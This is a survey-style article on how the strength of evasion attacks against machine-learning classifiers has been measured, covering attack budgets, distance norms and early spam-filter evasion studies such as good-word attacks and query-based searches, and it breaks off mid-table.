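# How attack strength against machine-learning classifiers has been measured, from added words in spam to pixel norms and token budgets

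## What an attack budget is and how norms measure a change

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It might sort email into spam and legitimate mail, software into harmful and harmless, or photographs by what they show. Developers usually build one with machine learning, by fitting its internal numbers to examples that people have labelled. Once the classifier is in use, some of its inputs come from people who want it to give the wrong answer, such as spammers who want their mail delivered. Evasion means changing an input so that an already trained classifier mislabels it.

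An attack budget is a limit on how much an attacker may change an input or how much effort the attack may take. A claim that a classifier withstands attack means little without one, because every classifier fails if the attacker may change everything. A spammer can get past any filter by replacing the whole advertisement with a genuine note from a colleague, but the message no longer advertises anything. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of the field's first decade, traces the study of such attacks on machine learning to work on spam filters in 2004. Since then, researchers have limited how many words may be added to a message, how much each pixel value in an image may change and, for language models, how many tokens, queries or hours an attack may use.

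A budget is one part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), separates white-box attacks, where the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training data, from black-box attacks, where the attacker knows little and can at most send inputs, called queries, and look at the responses. With the same limit of two changed words, a spammer who has the filter's weights can do far more than one who has to guess.

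### A filter with four words

Suppose a filter checks each email for the words "pills", "free", "meeting" and "thanks". Each word corresponds to a feature, a measured property of the input, which is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it does not. An advertisement for free pills has the feature vector (1, 1, 0, 0). The filter multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results to a fixed offset, and rejects the message if the total is zero or more. If the weights are +3 for "pills", +2 for "free", −2.5 for "meeting" and −2 for "thanks", and the offset is −1, the advertisement scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 and the filter rejects it.

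Real filters have worked in much the same way, with thousands of words. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) studied naive Bayes, which computes each word's score from counts, as the logarithm of how much more often the word appears in spam than in legitimate mail.

The spammer can get past the filter in several ways. Adding "meeting" and "thanks" lowers the total to −0.5. Deleting "pills" and adding "meeting" lowers it to −1.5. Both versions change two words and reach the inbox, but only the first still mentions the product.

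### Three ways a budget enters the analysis

One approach fixes a limit and asks how much damage the attacker can do inside it. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, a paper first published in 2014, worked this out for a spam filter of the kind above. Their attacker looks for the altered vector x′ with the lowest total score, subject to

Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ n_max,

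where n_max is the number of words the attacker may add or disguise. For a filter that adds up weights, the solution is easy. The attacker goes through the words from the heaviest weight to the lightest and switches each one that can lower the score, stopping at the limit. In the four-word example a limit of one word leads to deleting "pills", which leaves a score of 1, still spam. A limit of two lets the attacker add "meeting" as well and get through. Biggio and his co-authors trained eight filters on 10,000 emails, tested them on the next 10,000, and repeated the test with larger and larger limits. Without an attack the eight performed about equally well. By the time the attacker could change between 30 and 50 words, depending on the filter, all the test spam passed.

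Another approach sets no limit in advance and looks for the evasion with the lowest cost. This needs a cost function, which scores each change or each altered input by how undesirable it is to the attacker. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, defined a classifier's minimal adversarial cost as the lowest cost among all the inputs it accepts. Suppose the cost is 5 for deleting "pills", 2 for deleting "free", and 1 for adding either harmless word. The lowest-cost evasion is then to add both harmless words, for a total of 2, while deleting "pills" and adding "meeting" would total 6. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) treats this minimum as a measure of security, with a higher minimum meaning a more secure model. The true minimum can be hard to compute, though. A search that finds some working attack gives only an upper bound on it,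 so the classifier may be weaker than that figure suggests.

Dalvi and colleagues had already used a third formulation, in which the attacker maximises gain minus cost. Their spammer edits a message only if the cheapest successful edit costs less than delivery is worth. If delivery is worth 3 in the example, adding two words at a total cost of 2 leaves a net gain of 1. If it is worth 1.5, the spammer leaves the message alone and the filter blocks it. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (2016) uses a similar attacker, who gains nothing from a change if the message is still classified as malicious. This third formulation is the most realistic and requires the most information. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows the other's costs and gains, but conceded that this is unlikely in practice.

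Later work mostly keeps to the first two. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) sorts evasion attacks into fixed-budget and minimum-norm families. Minimum-norm results can be converted into fixed-budget ones. Let ε be the largest change allowed. If a tester knows the smallest successful change for every input in a test set, the share of inputs that survive at limit ε is the share whose smallest successful change is larger than ε. Plotting that share for every ε gives a curve, and a test at a single limit gives one point on it. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) show in *Adversarial Frontiers* that one point can mislead because the curves of two classifiers can cross. When they moved ε away from the usual reference value on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 17 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking under one common way of measuring change.

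The two families also produce different attacks. A least-cost attacker stops just past the decision boundary. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* that the defender can undo such an attack by adjusting the threshold slightly, so an attacker with budget left has reason to use it. In the example, moving the offset from −1 to −0.4 would catch the message with two added words, which would then score +0.1, but would still miss the one without "pills".

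### Four norms and an edit distance

All of this depends on how one measures a change. When features are numbers, researchers usually take the difference between the altered and the original vector, feature by feature, and summarise those differences in a single figure called a norm. Write δᵢ for the difference in feature i. Four norms recur throughout the literature:

- L0 is the number of features that changed at all.
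- L1 is the summed size of the changes, Σ |δᵢ|.
- L2 is the straight-line length of the change, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- L∞ is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.

(Strictly speaking L0 is not a norm, since doubling every change leaves it where it was, but the field calls it one.)

A vector of four measurements, each on a scale from 0 to 1, might be (0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.7). Change A raises only the first value, by 0.6, giving (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.7). Change B raises all four values by 0.2, giving (0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9).

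| Norm | Change A | Change B | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 4 | A |
| L1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | A |
| L2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | B |
| L∞ | 0.6 | 0.2 | B |

Which change is smaller depends on the norm. In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) describe an attacker by the set of all alterations the attacker can make, and a small example in the paper allows any alteration within an L1 distance of 0.75. That limit permits A but not B, whereas an L2 limit of 0.5 would permit B but not A. If a classifier withstands B but is fooled by A, a test can reveal this weakness under the L1 limit but not under the L2 limit.

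The choice of norm also affects what kind of change an attacker makes. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) describes this effect for attackers who minimise distance. L0 favours changes to very few features, of any size. L1 also favours concentrated changes, but it counts the size of each change as well. L2 leads to small changes spread over more features, and L∞ to a small, even change across the whole input.

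With yes/no features, L0, L1 and L2 all rank attacks in the same order. Each altered feature changes by exactly 1, so L1 equals L0, and L2 is the square root of L0. L∞ equals 1 for any change, however many features it alters, so an L∞ limit on the four-word filter would either forbid all edits or permit all of them.

The L2 length of a change also depends on how many features change, so an ε is close to meaningless unless the norm and the number of features are given. A change of 0.2 to each of four features has an L2 length of 0.4, while the same change to each of 400 features has a length of 4. L∞ is 0.2 in both cases. Li, Li and colleagues (2018) write in *Security Matters* that researchers who work with pictures of different sizes often prefer L∞ for this reason.

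A norm can also count some changes more than others. Multiplying each |δᵢ| by a weight before adding turns L1 into a cost function of the kind Lowd and Meek used. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) gives the example of the link in a spam message, which should weigh more than an ordinary word because the sender can hardly do without it.

That paper calls L1 a natural measure of edit distance for spam, but the two differ slightly. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. It applies to the text itself, so order matters, and it depends on whether the unit is the character or the word. Turning "free" into "fr3e" is one character substitution. Adding "meeting" to a message is one insertion if the unit is the word, and eight if it is the character, counting the space. Replacing "free" with "meeting"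 is one word substitution, but it switches one feature off and another on, so the L1 distance is 2. Turning "free pills" into "pills free" takes two word edits but doesn't change the filter's vector.

### Vectors and the objects behind them

That last case shows a gap that norms don't account for, between the vectors a classifier works on and the real objects they represent, such as emails, programs or transactions. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call these the feature space and the problem space. A feature mapping turns each object into a vector, but the mapping usually can't be reversed. Many messages share the vector (1, 1, 0, 0), and in other domains some vectors correspond to no working object.

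In the spam experiment described above, Biggio, Fumera and Roli edited the emails' feature vectors but not the emails themselves. This shortcut is fairly harmless for single words, because an attacker can nearly always add a word to an email. It is not harmless for programs, where deleting an instruction may break the program and adding one may change features the attacker meant to leave alone. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. They ask anyone who designs an attack on real objects to state which transformations the attacker can carry out, what the altered object must still do, how it will look plausible to a person who inspects it, and which ordinary clean-up steps, such as removing unused code, it must survive. They argue that a cap on the size of the feature change matters less for such attacks.

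### Three meanings of attack strength

"Attack strength" most often means the size of the change to the input. Biggio and Roli use it this way when they plot a classifier's accuracy against attack strength, measured for example by how much an image is distorted. The classifier that is most accurate on unchanged inputs may also lose accuracy fastest as attacks get stronger.

An attack budget can also mean the work of finding the change. Lowd and Meek counted the queries an attacker needs. Scionis and colleagues separately measure the size of the change, with ε, and the computation spent on the search, with a query budget. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) computes the exact lowest-cost way to evade a detector of fraudulent websites, then notes that an attacker with few queries may never find it. A test with such an attacker would make the detector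 look safer than it is.

Changing a message can also make it serve the attacker's purpose less well. Lowd and Meek measured every change from the email that makes the best sales pitch, because they reasoned that any departure from it sells less. Dalvi and colleagues describe a spammer who stops editing while the message still helps to sell the product.

One of the three can be large while another is small. NIST recounts a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation. Cropping a picture takes seconds, and it is usually a large change under any of the four norms. By contrast, AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, makes up to 7,566 queries,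 by Scionis and colleagues' count, to look for changes within a small fixed limit. An attacker can also make a larger change to save work on the real target. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) reports that attacks built for maximum confidence, which need larger changes, tend to work better on a classifier other than the one used to build them.

### Questions to ask of a budget

The first test of any attack budget is whether a larger one means more work for a real attacker. A cap on added words does poorly on this test because a script can add fifty words as easily as five. A cap on deleted words does better because deleting words weakens the spam's sales pitch.

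A limit can also exclude attacks that are easy to carry out in practice. A small limit on pixel changes rules out the cropped phishing image, so a detector could pass the test and still miss what phishers were sending.

Not every paper justifies its choice of measure. Biggio, Corona and colleagues argued that a distance should reflect the effort or cost of manipulation, and that limiting the number of changed words keeps the spam's meaning intact. Lowd and Meek said they chose costs that were "easy to analyze" but still captured interesting problems. Kantchelian and colleagues found that earlier work on gradient-based evasion had mostly used L2 by default. Convenience is a legitimate reason to choose a measure, but it doesn't show that the measure reflects an attacker's effort.

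## Spam filters, 2004 to 2005: counting added words and pricing changes

The first studies of evasion mostly measured a spammer's effort by counting words. The word was a natural unit because many filters of the time used naive Bayes, which adds up a weight for each word.

### How naive Bayes scores a message

Naive Bayes compares the probability that a message is spam, given its words, with the probability that it is legitimate. The ratio depends on how common spam is overall and on how often each kind of mail contains this particular combination of words. Nobody has enough mail to count combinations, so the method assumes that within each kind of mail every word occurs independently of the others. That is the "naive" part, and it is false for ordinary language, where "interest" and "rate" tend to turn up together. But it reduces the ratio to a product with one factor per word, and taking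 logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log [P(spam | x) / P(legit | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legit)]

Each term in the sum is the weight of one word. In *Will Filters Kill Spam?* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham gives the example of "cash", which occurs in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 3 of 500 legitimate ones. It is about 33 times as common in spam, so its weight is the natural logarithm of 33, or 3.5. A word that is twenty times as common in legitimate mail has a weight of −3.0, which nearly cancels the weight of "cash". Since word order makes no difference, innocent words listed at the bottom of an advertisement count as much as the words in the advertisement itself.

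The threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Dalvi and colleagues gave the filter 1 point for a correct decision and took away 1 point for a missed spam message and 10, 100 or 1,000 points for a lost legitimate one. With those values, the filter should reject a message only if the odds that it is spam exceed 5.5, 50.5 or 500.5 to one, which are thresholds of 1.7, 3.9 and 6.2 on the logarithmic scale. A larger penalty for losing legitimate mail therefore means the spammer has to lower a message's score by less to get it through. Even without an attack, the number of missed spam messages in one of their collections rose from 94 to 165 out of 481 as that penalty went from 10 to 1,000.

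### A price for every change

Dalvi and colleagues wrote the search for the cheapest evasion as a problem with a price for each change. A message that scores above the threshold has a gap to close, and each change closes part of it:

minimise Σ cⱼzⱼ, subject to Σ gⱼzⱼ ≥ gap and zⱼ ∈ {0, 1},

where cⱼ is the price of change j, gⱼ is the amount by which it lowers the score, and zⱼ is 1 if the spammer makes the change and 0 otherwise. (A further condition allows at most one change per feature.) This is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers, since nobody can add 0.6 of a word.

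When all changes cost the same, the spammer can start with the most effective one and work down. This can fail when costs differ. Suppose a message has to lose 4 points. One word takes off 3 points at a cost of 3, and another takes off 4 points at a cost of 5. The first word takes off more points per unit of cost, but a spammer who starts with it has to add the second as well, for a total of 8. Adding only the second word costs 5. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Dalvi and colleagues made it manageable by rounding the scores to whole numbers, solving for small score reductions first, and using those results to solve for larger ones.

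Since the spammer pays for a disguise only if it costs less than delivery is worth, the value of delivery sets the limit. In the experiments a delivered spam message was worth 20 and a blocked one nothing. That single figure produced three different limits:

- Adding a word cost 1, so the spammer could add 20 words.
- Adding a character cost 0.1, so the spammer could add 200 characters.
- Replacing a word with a synonym from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, cost 1, so the spammer could replace 20 words.

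(The rule as written requires a cost below 20, but the paper gives 20 and 200 as the numbers allowed.)

One of the two test collections was Ling-Spam, which holds 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that reached the same list. With the penalty for a lost legitimate message at 10, the two filters missed the following numbers of spam messages:

| Attack | Limit | Ordinary naive Bayes | Adversary-aware filter |
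|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 94 | not reported |
| Added words | 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Added characters | 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 20 words | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words was enough to get every spam message past the ordinary filter. The spammer in this test knew every weight in the filter and probably also benefited from the choice of legitimate mail, which came from linguists' discussions full of specialist terms that rarely appear in spam. Replacing words with synonyms worked less well because most words have only a few.

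The adversary-aware filter identifies the spam messages that a spammer facing these prices would have changed into the one it received, and counts their probabilities as evidence that the message is spam. Against added words and characters, this returned the number of missed spam messages to its level before the attack. The filter also blocked fewer legitimate messages than the ordinary one. When a spammer disguises everything, little undisguised spam remains, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate.

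These results are close to the best such a defence could achieve, because the simulated spammer used exactly the strategy the filter was designed to counter. One of the paper's lemmas suggests a way round the defence. Every change in a minimum-cost disguise is necessary, so undoing any one of them makes the message recognisable as spam again. If a spammer adds a few more good words than necessary, this pattern no longer holds, and the message no longer meets the filter's test for a disguise. The experiments did not include a spammer who did this.

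Dalvi and colleagues did not get their prices from spammers either, and they describe the charge per character as hypothetical. An added word and a synonym both cost 1, although only the synonym changes the sales pitch. The framework could use real prices if anyone could find them out.

### Adding 10 to 400 words

Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tried a much less informed attack. They took one very short advertisement for an anti-spyware program and added 10, 25, 50, 100, 200, 300 or 400 words to it, making 1,000 versions at each length. The words came either from a dictionary or from a list of common English words, minus those that looked like spam. They ran the messages through two free filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, trained on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages from public collections.

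CRM114 caught every version. Adding common words pushed its median score further towards spam, perhaps because CRM114 uses sequences of words and some of the random sequences resembled spam.

SpamBayes, which sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure, was easier to fool. With 50 common words added, it rated 984 of the 1,000 messages unsure and none legitimate. With 100, it rated 943 legitimate. John Graham-Cumming, who developed the POPFile filter, says in his 2006 review *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that 50 words are enough to get past SpamBayes. That is true only if an "unsure" rating counts as success, which depends on whether the user looks at such mail.

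The SpamBayes developers found the result odd. In *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a thread on their mailing list, Pitt (2004) pointed out that the test message had lost almost all its headers, the lines that record where an email came from and how it travelled. Pitt also suspected that 3,000 legitimate messages from a public collection contain many more common words than one person's mail. In the same thread, Meyer (2004) reran the test with the same advertisement, training the filter once on public mail and once on a private collection. The table gives the number of messages out of 1,000 that SpamBayes rated legitimate. Both of Meyer's columns use common words and a filter trained on every message.

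| Words added | Wittel and Wu, dictionary words | Wittel and Wu, common words | Meyer, public mail | Meyer, private mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 39 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 319 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 943 | 781 | 0 |
| 200 | 269 | 1,000 | 986 | 0 |
| 300 | 829 | 1,000 | 997 | 0 |
| 400 | 858 | 1,000 | 975 | 0 |

Adding 400 words got nearly every message through one copy of SpamBayes and none through the private copy, although it moved many messages there from spam to unsure. Under a different training scheme, adding more words eventually made the filter rate more messages as spam. It rated 706 of the 1,000 messages as spam with 50 words added, and 954 with 400.

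Users saw the same thing with real spam. In *Weird Spam* (2004), an exchange on the SpamBayes users' list, one user's filter gave a message full of random words a 1% chance of being spam, while Meyer's filter gave it 99%.

### Which words, and how the spammer finds them

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, looked for a way to compare words by how much they help spam get past a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users and tested them on 10,000 messages from the first eight days of May 2004. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, now better known as logistic regression. Both add up word weights, but maximum entropy fits all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail. They set each filter's threshold so that it rejected 10% of the legitimate mail, though part of that 10% came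 from users labelling messages wrongly.

They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. On this scale, adding a word with a weight of −0.01 provides 1% of the score reduction that message needs to pass the filter, and adding any set of words whose weights sum to −1 gets half of all blocked spam through. The best single word had a weight of −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter.

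A spammer who gets no feedback has to guess which words are good. Lowd and Meek tried guessing with three kinds of word list. The simplest was random words from a dictionary. The second was the most frequent words in a sample of ordinary English, taken from Reuters news articles, written and spoken British English, or Usenet discussion groups. The third was words that are much more frequent in one of those samples than in a public archive of spam. The table gives the number of words needed to get the median blocked message past the filter, extrapolated from the typical weight of the words in each list.

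| Source of words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | −132 | −555 |
| Frequent words, Reuters | 1,350 | 1,420 |
| Frequent words, written English | 1,920 | 2,110 |
| Frequent words, spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 |
| Frequent words, Usenet | 898 | 845 |
| Frequent relative to spam, Reuters | 112 | 735 |
| Frequent relative to spam, written English | 133 | 305 |
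| Frequent relative to spam, spoken English | 159 | 256 |
| Frequent relative to spam, Usenet | 257 | 149 |

The negative numbers mean that random dictionary words made messages look more like spam. Adding 132 of them would have roughly doubled the median message's distance above the naive Bayes threshold. Because spammers were already padding their messages with random words, such words had become more typical of spam than of legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming had seen something similar in a 2004 test of random words on POPFile, which let through only 0.04% of the modified messages.

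The number of added words therefore does not measure the strength of an attack, even on a single filter. Adding a hundred words could bring a message most of the way to the inbox or move it further away. Graham's filter is an extreme case. It considers only the fifteen most telling words in a message, so adding neutral words does not change the score, no matter how many are added.

Lowd and Meek's headline figure for a spammer without feedback is 150 words or fewer. It uses the best word source for each filter, which was Reuters for naive Bayes (112 words) and Usenet for maximum entropy (149 words). But the best source for one filter was the worst for the other, and a spammer without feedback has no obvious way to know which filter is in use. The safest single choice in the table is spoken English, which requires 159 words for one filter and 256 for the other.

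A spammer needs far fewer added words with an account behind the filter that shows which test messages arrive. Lowd and Meek's procedure starts with one message that passes and one that does not, and changes the first into the second one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The spammer now has two nearly identical messages on either side of the threshold. The next step is to add each dictionary word in turn to the message that was just barely blocked, and any word that gets it through is counted as good. A quick version of the attack stops once it has found enough good words. A more thorough version also ranks them by testing each one together with a spammy word to see which outweighs the other.

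| Attack | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, best source | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Thirty added words were now enough to get past either filter. Later reductions took far more queries per word. Against naive Bayes, the quick attack reduced the number of words needed by 53 using about 3,100 queries, or 58 per word. The thorough attack reduced it by another 30 using about 59,000 more queries, or nearly 2,000 per word.

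Feedback also changed which filter was easier to beat. Naive Bayes was slightly easier without it, but maximum entropy was much easier with it, because that filter gave some words very large weights and the spammer could find them. Maximum entropy was also more accurate on ordinary mail, missing 31% fewer spam messages. When Lowd and Meek trained a version of it with smaller weights, each attack needed 60 to 100% more words, but that version was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. Anyone choosing between the two filters would have to know whether spammers could test their messages, which a limit on added words does not specify.

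The number of queries a spammer can justify depends on the size of the mailing. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable if the resulting word list gets 10 million emails past a filter, but thought 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Their other paper that year, on reverse-engineering classifiers, made the number of queries a theoretical measure of difficulty.

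### What an extra word cost a spammer

Sending longer messages cost very little. Graham mentions a spammer who charged a flat $22,000 to mail 250 million addresses, which is less than a hundredth of a cent per address. If that fee equaled Dalvi and colleagues' gain of 20, each added word would have to cost $1,100 over the whole mailing. But a seven-letter word and a space would add only about 2 gigabytes to the data sent, and spammers often did not pay for sending it. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, a talk for the security company Sophos, lists networks of hijacked computers among the ways spammers sent their mail.

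Charging spammers for each message would have raised their costs substantially, but nobody charged them for each word. A SpamAssassin developer's notes on a 2004 anti-spam conference, published by Apache (2004), include a calculation for a mailing that produces 30 sales per million messages. A charge of a tenth of a cent per message would add $33 to the cost of each sale.

Adding the words also took little labour. Graham observed in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that spam software could insert random words or break up suspicious ones, but that only a person could rewrite a message in less spammy language. Lowd and Meek noted that an attacker could search the web for paragraphs rich in good words, which would also hide that the words came from a list. *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) describes a 2005 experiment by Webb and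 colleagues that mixed spam with portions of legitimate messages. The accuracy of four filters fell from as much as 98% to between 50% and 75%. Webb and colleagues varied the proportion of spam to legitimate text, using twice as much of one as of the other, and did not count words.

Finding the right words could be difficult, at least when each recipient had a personal filter. Graham thought this would stop spammers, because the most innocent words in anyone's mail are the names of friends and the vocabulary of work. Graham-Cumming showed that such words could be found by sending 10,000 messages to a single user. Each contained a web bug, a remote image that tells the sender when someone opens the message. Peters (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, a discussion on the Python mailing list, called this an expensive process for a spammer, and a user could stop it by turning off remote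 images. Graham-Cumming replied with an easier method. He had looked at the uncommon words on web pages near the target's email address, and about 40% of them occurred only in legitimate mail. Spammers already collected addresses from such pages, so they could have collected the words at the same time.

Lost sales are harder to assess. Peters, like Dalvi and colleagues, assumed that the message still has to sell something. Graham expected neutral language to cut responses, perhaps by enough to put most spammers out of business. Neither Peters nor Graham had figures for edited and unedited versions of the same pitch. Techdirt's *In Getting Through Filters, Spammers Forget The Real Goal* (2003) countered this kind of argument by saying that many spammers charged by the size of their list and so cared less about sales. The $22,000 flat fee fits that description. The spammer had already been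 paid even if the advertiser sold nothing, though that advertiser might not come back.

Added words need not spoil the pitch, because the reader may never see them. Graham-Cumming's talk, which drew on 28 million spam messages from July 2003 to April 2004, described "invisible ink", white text on a white background, as a lasting favourite. In one example, a friendly note from "Mom" appeared in white below the word "Viagra". *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024), which studies text hidden in this way, lists Wittel and Wu's paper among the earliest work on the subject. For this kind of attack, Dalvi and colleagues' price of 1 per word was too high, and their price for a synonym may well have been too low.

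Retraining the filters probably added the most to the spammer's work. Lowd and Meek simulated a spammer who added words from a list of 1,000, stopping when the message got through or after 100 words. This reduced the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and more than 99%, depending on the filter and the list. Lowd and Meek then retrained both filters on mail that included the disguised messages, and the filters again blocked about as much spam as before the attack, even when the spammer kept using the same list. The spammer would then need a new list, because adding more words from the old one would not help.

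In Dalvi and colleagues' simulation of repeated rounds, words went in and out of use. After a spammer had used a good word heavily, the retrained filter treated it as suspicious, so the spammer dropped it. The filter then retrained again, and the word became useful once more. Disguised spellings also stopped helping spammers. In Graham's filter, "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848, while "V1agra", which hardly any legitimate sender would write, had reached 0.9998.

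User reports suggest that retraining did not always keep up. Hartley (2004), in *Spammers Attempts to Circumvent Baynesian Filter*, wrote that SpamBayes had caught more than 90% of spam until early that year. Since February, spammers had been adding short stories and lists of innocent words, and SpamBayes now rated more than half of the spam no higher than suspect. On the mailing list of NANOG, a group of North American network operators, one contributor said that messages with random dictionary words got through much more often than messages without them. That seems to contradict Lowd and Meek's results, but the contributor was describing the filters people actually had, not what a well-kept filter could do. Spammers were also using more tricks per message. Microsoft's figures in the Apache notes put the average for Hotmail's spam sample at 1.33 in 2003 and 1.73 in 2004.

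Retraining also let spammers attack the filter through its training data. In *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) shared with the SpamBayes list a paper reporting that control of 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless. Graham-Cumming had tried a cruder method in 2006 on a filter that retrained itself on every message. He interspersed real spam with messages whose body was a single made-up eight-letter word. Each new word slightly lowered the spam probability of all other words. When he sent 100 of these messages for every real one, 341,700 in total, 101 of the 3,417 real spam messages got through without any words added to them.

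## Finding the cheapest evasion, 2005 to 2014: cost functions and queries

Lowd and Meek's good-word experiments showed that a spammer with a test account needs to add far fewer words. In *Adversarial Learning*, published the same year, they worked out how close such a spammer can get to the minimum-cost disguise and how many test messages the search takes.

The spammer in their model starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. The spammer knows which features the filter uses but not their weights, and can query the filter by sending any message to the test account. The goal is to find a single low-cost message that passes, which doesn't require working out how the whole filter behaves.

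### The linear cost function

Lowd and Meek measured cost with a weighted sum of the changes:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − x*ᵢ|,

where x* is the message the spammer would most like to send and aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest value of a(x) among all the messages the filter accepts. Prices can differ, so removing the product's name can cost more than removing most other words. In the uniform version every price is 1. With yes/no features, the cost is then simply the number of words whose presence changes.

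Lowd and Meek chose this kind of function partly because it is "easy to analyze". They gave a similar reason for using the uniform version, which can express less but makes some problems tractable.

The difficulty of the search depends on both the cost function and the classifier. If all messages have the same cost, the spammer needs no queries, because the accepted message they start with already has the lowest cost. If the classifier accepts only two messages and the spammer starts with the higher-cost one, finding the other takes a lucky guess or an exhaustive search.

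Lowd and Meek called a search efficient if the number of queries is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. This is a loose standard for anyone who has to send the messages. If a search needed as many queries as the square of the dictionary's size, it would count as efficient, but a 23,000-word dictionary would require 529 million queries.

### Continuous features: one change is enough

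Suppose the features in the four-word filter could take any value, not just 0 or 1. The advertisement for free pills scores 4 and has to lose slightly more than 4 points. At the prices used earlier, the spammer can compare how many points each feature takes off per unit of cost:

| Feature | Weight | Price | Points per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pills" | +3 | 5 | 0.6 |
| "free" | +2 | 2 | 1 |
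| "meeting" | −2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| "thanks" | −2 | 1 | 2 |

Raising "meeting" lowers the score most per unit of cost, so the minimum-cost evasion changes only that feature. Raising it by 1.6 lowers the score by 4 points at a cost of 1.6.

The spammer still has to learn the weights. As in the good-word attack, the spammer first changes one message into the other, one feature at a time, until the filter's verdict flips. The last feature changed must have some weight. The spammer adjusts that feature in smaller and smaller steps until the message is almost exactly on the threshold, then moves the message a known distance away. The spammer then measures how much each of the other features has to change to flip the verdict again, which is half as much for a feature with twice the weight.

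This search finds an evasion whose cost is at most 1 + ε times the minimum, for any ε the spammer chooses. Here ε is an approximation factor, not a limit on the size of a change. Extra precision takes few additional queries, because each one halves the remaining uncertainty.

### Yes/no features: at most twice the minimum

An email can't contain 1.6 of the word "meeting" if the filter only checks whether the word is there. In the four-word example, the spammer has to add "thanks" as well, which raises the cost to 2. With thousands of words, finding the best combination becomes much harder.

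Lowd and Meek proved that it can be hard even to tell whether a given word affects the classifier's verdict. A word with a very small weight changes the verdict only if the rest of the message scores almost exactly at the threshold. Finding such a message can amount to finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total, which is NP-hard.

Their algorithm therefore searches for a disguise without trying to learn all the weights. It starts with the accepted message and lists every change that separates it from the ideal spam. It then undoes any change that isn't needed to get the message accepted, and replaces two changes with a single new one wherever the filter would still accept the result. Each step reduces the number of changes by one. The search stops when neither kind of step works, and the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes needed to evade the filter.

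The proof works by comparing changes. Suppose the ideal spam has to lose G points and the cheapest disguise does this with m changes. At least one of those changes must take off G/m points or more. Now suppose the search has stopped at a disguise with more than 2m changes. Every change in it is necessary, so if the spammer left one out, the rest would take off less than G points. The rest still contain at least m pairs, so some pair must take off less than G/m. The spammer could have replaced that pair with the single change worth G/m, which means that the search would not have stopped. (If the two disguises share some changes, a similar argument works for the ones they don't share.)

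The search can miss the minimum. For example, a message has to lose 4 points, and two available words would take off 2 points each. The search has found a disguise that uses three other words, which take off 1.5 points each. Removing any of the three leaves a reduction of only 3 points, and replacing two of them with one 2-point word gives 3.5. The search therefore stops at three changes, although the two 2-point words would have been enough.

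The proof depends on measuring the cost of a disguise by the number of words changed, which may or may not matter to spammers. This measure counts every change equally. If some changes counted more than others, replacing two changes with one could raise the total cost.

### What the search took in practice

Lowd and Meek tested the algorithm on naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters with almost 290,000 features, trained on the same Hotmail data as their good-word experiments. The simulated spammer could use only words from one of three English lists: 23,000 from a dictionary, the 1,000 most common in the training mail, or 1,000 chosen at random. The cost function counted 1 for each word added or disguised. They ran the algorithm 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

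| Word list | Filter | Changes: median (maximum) | Queries: median (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
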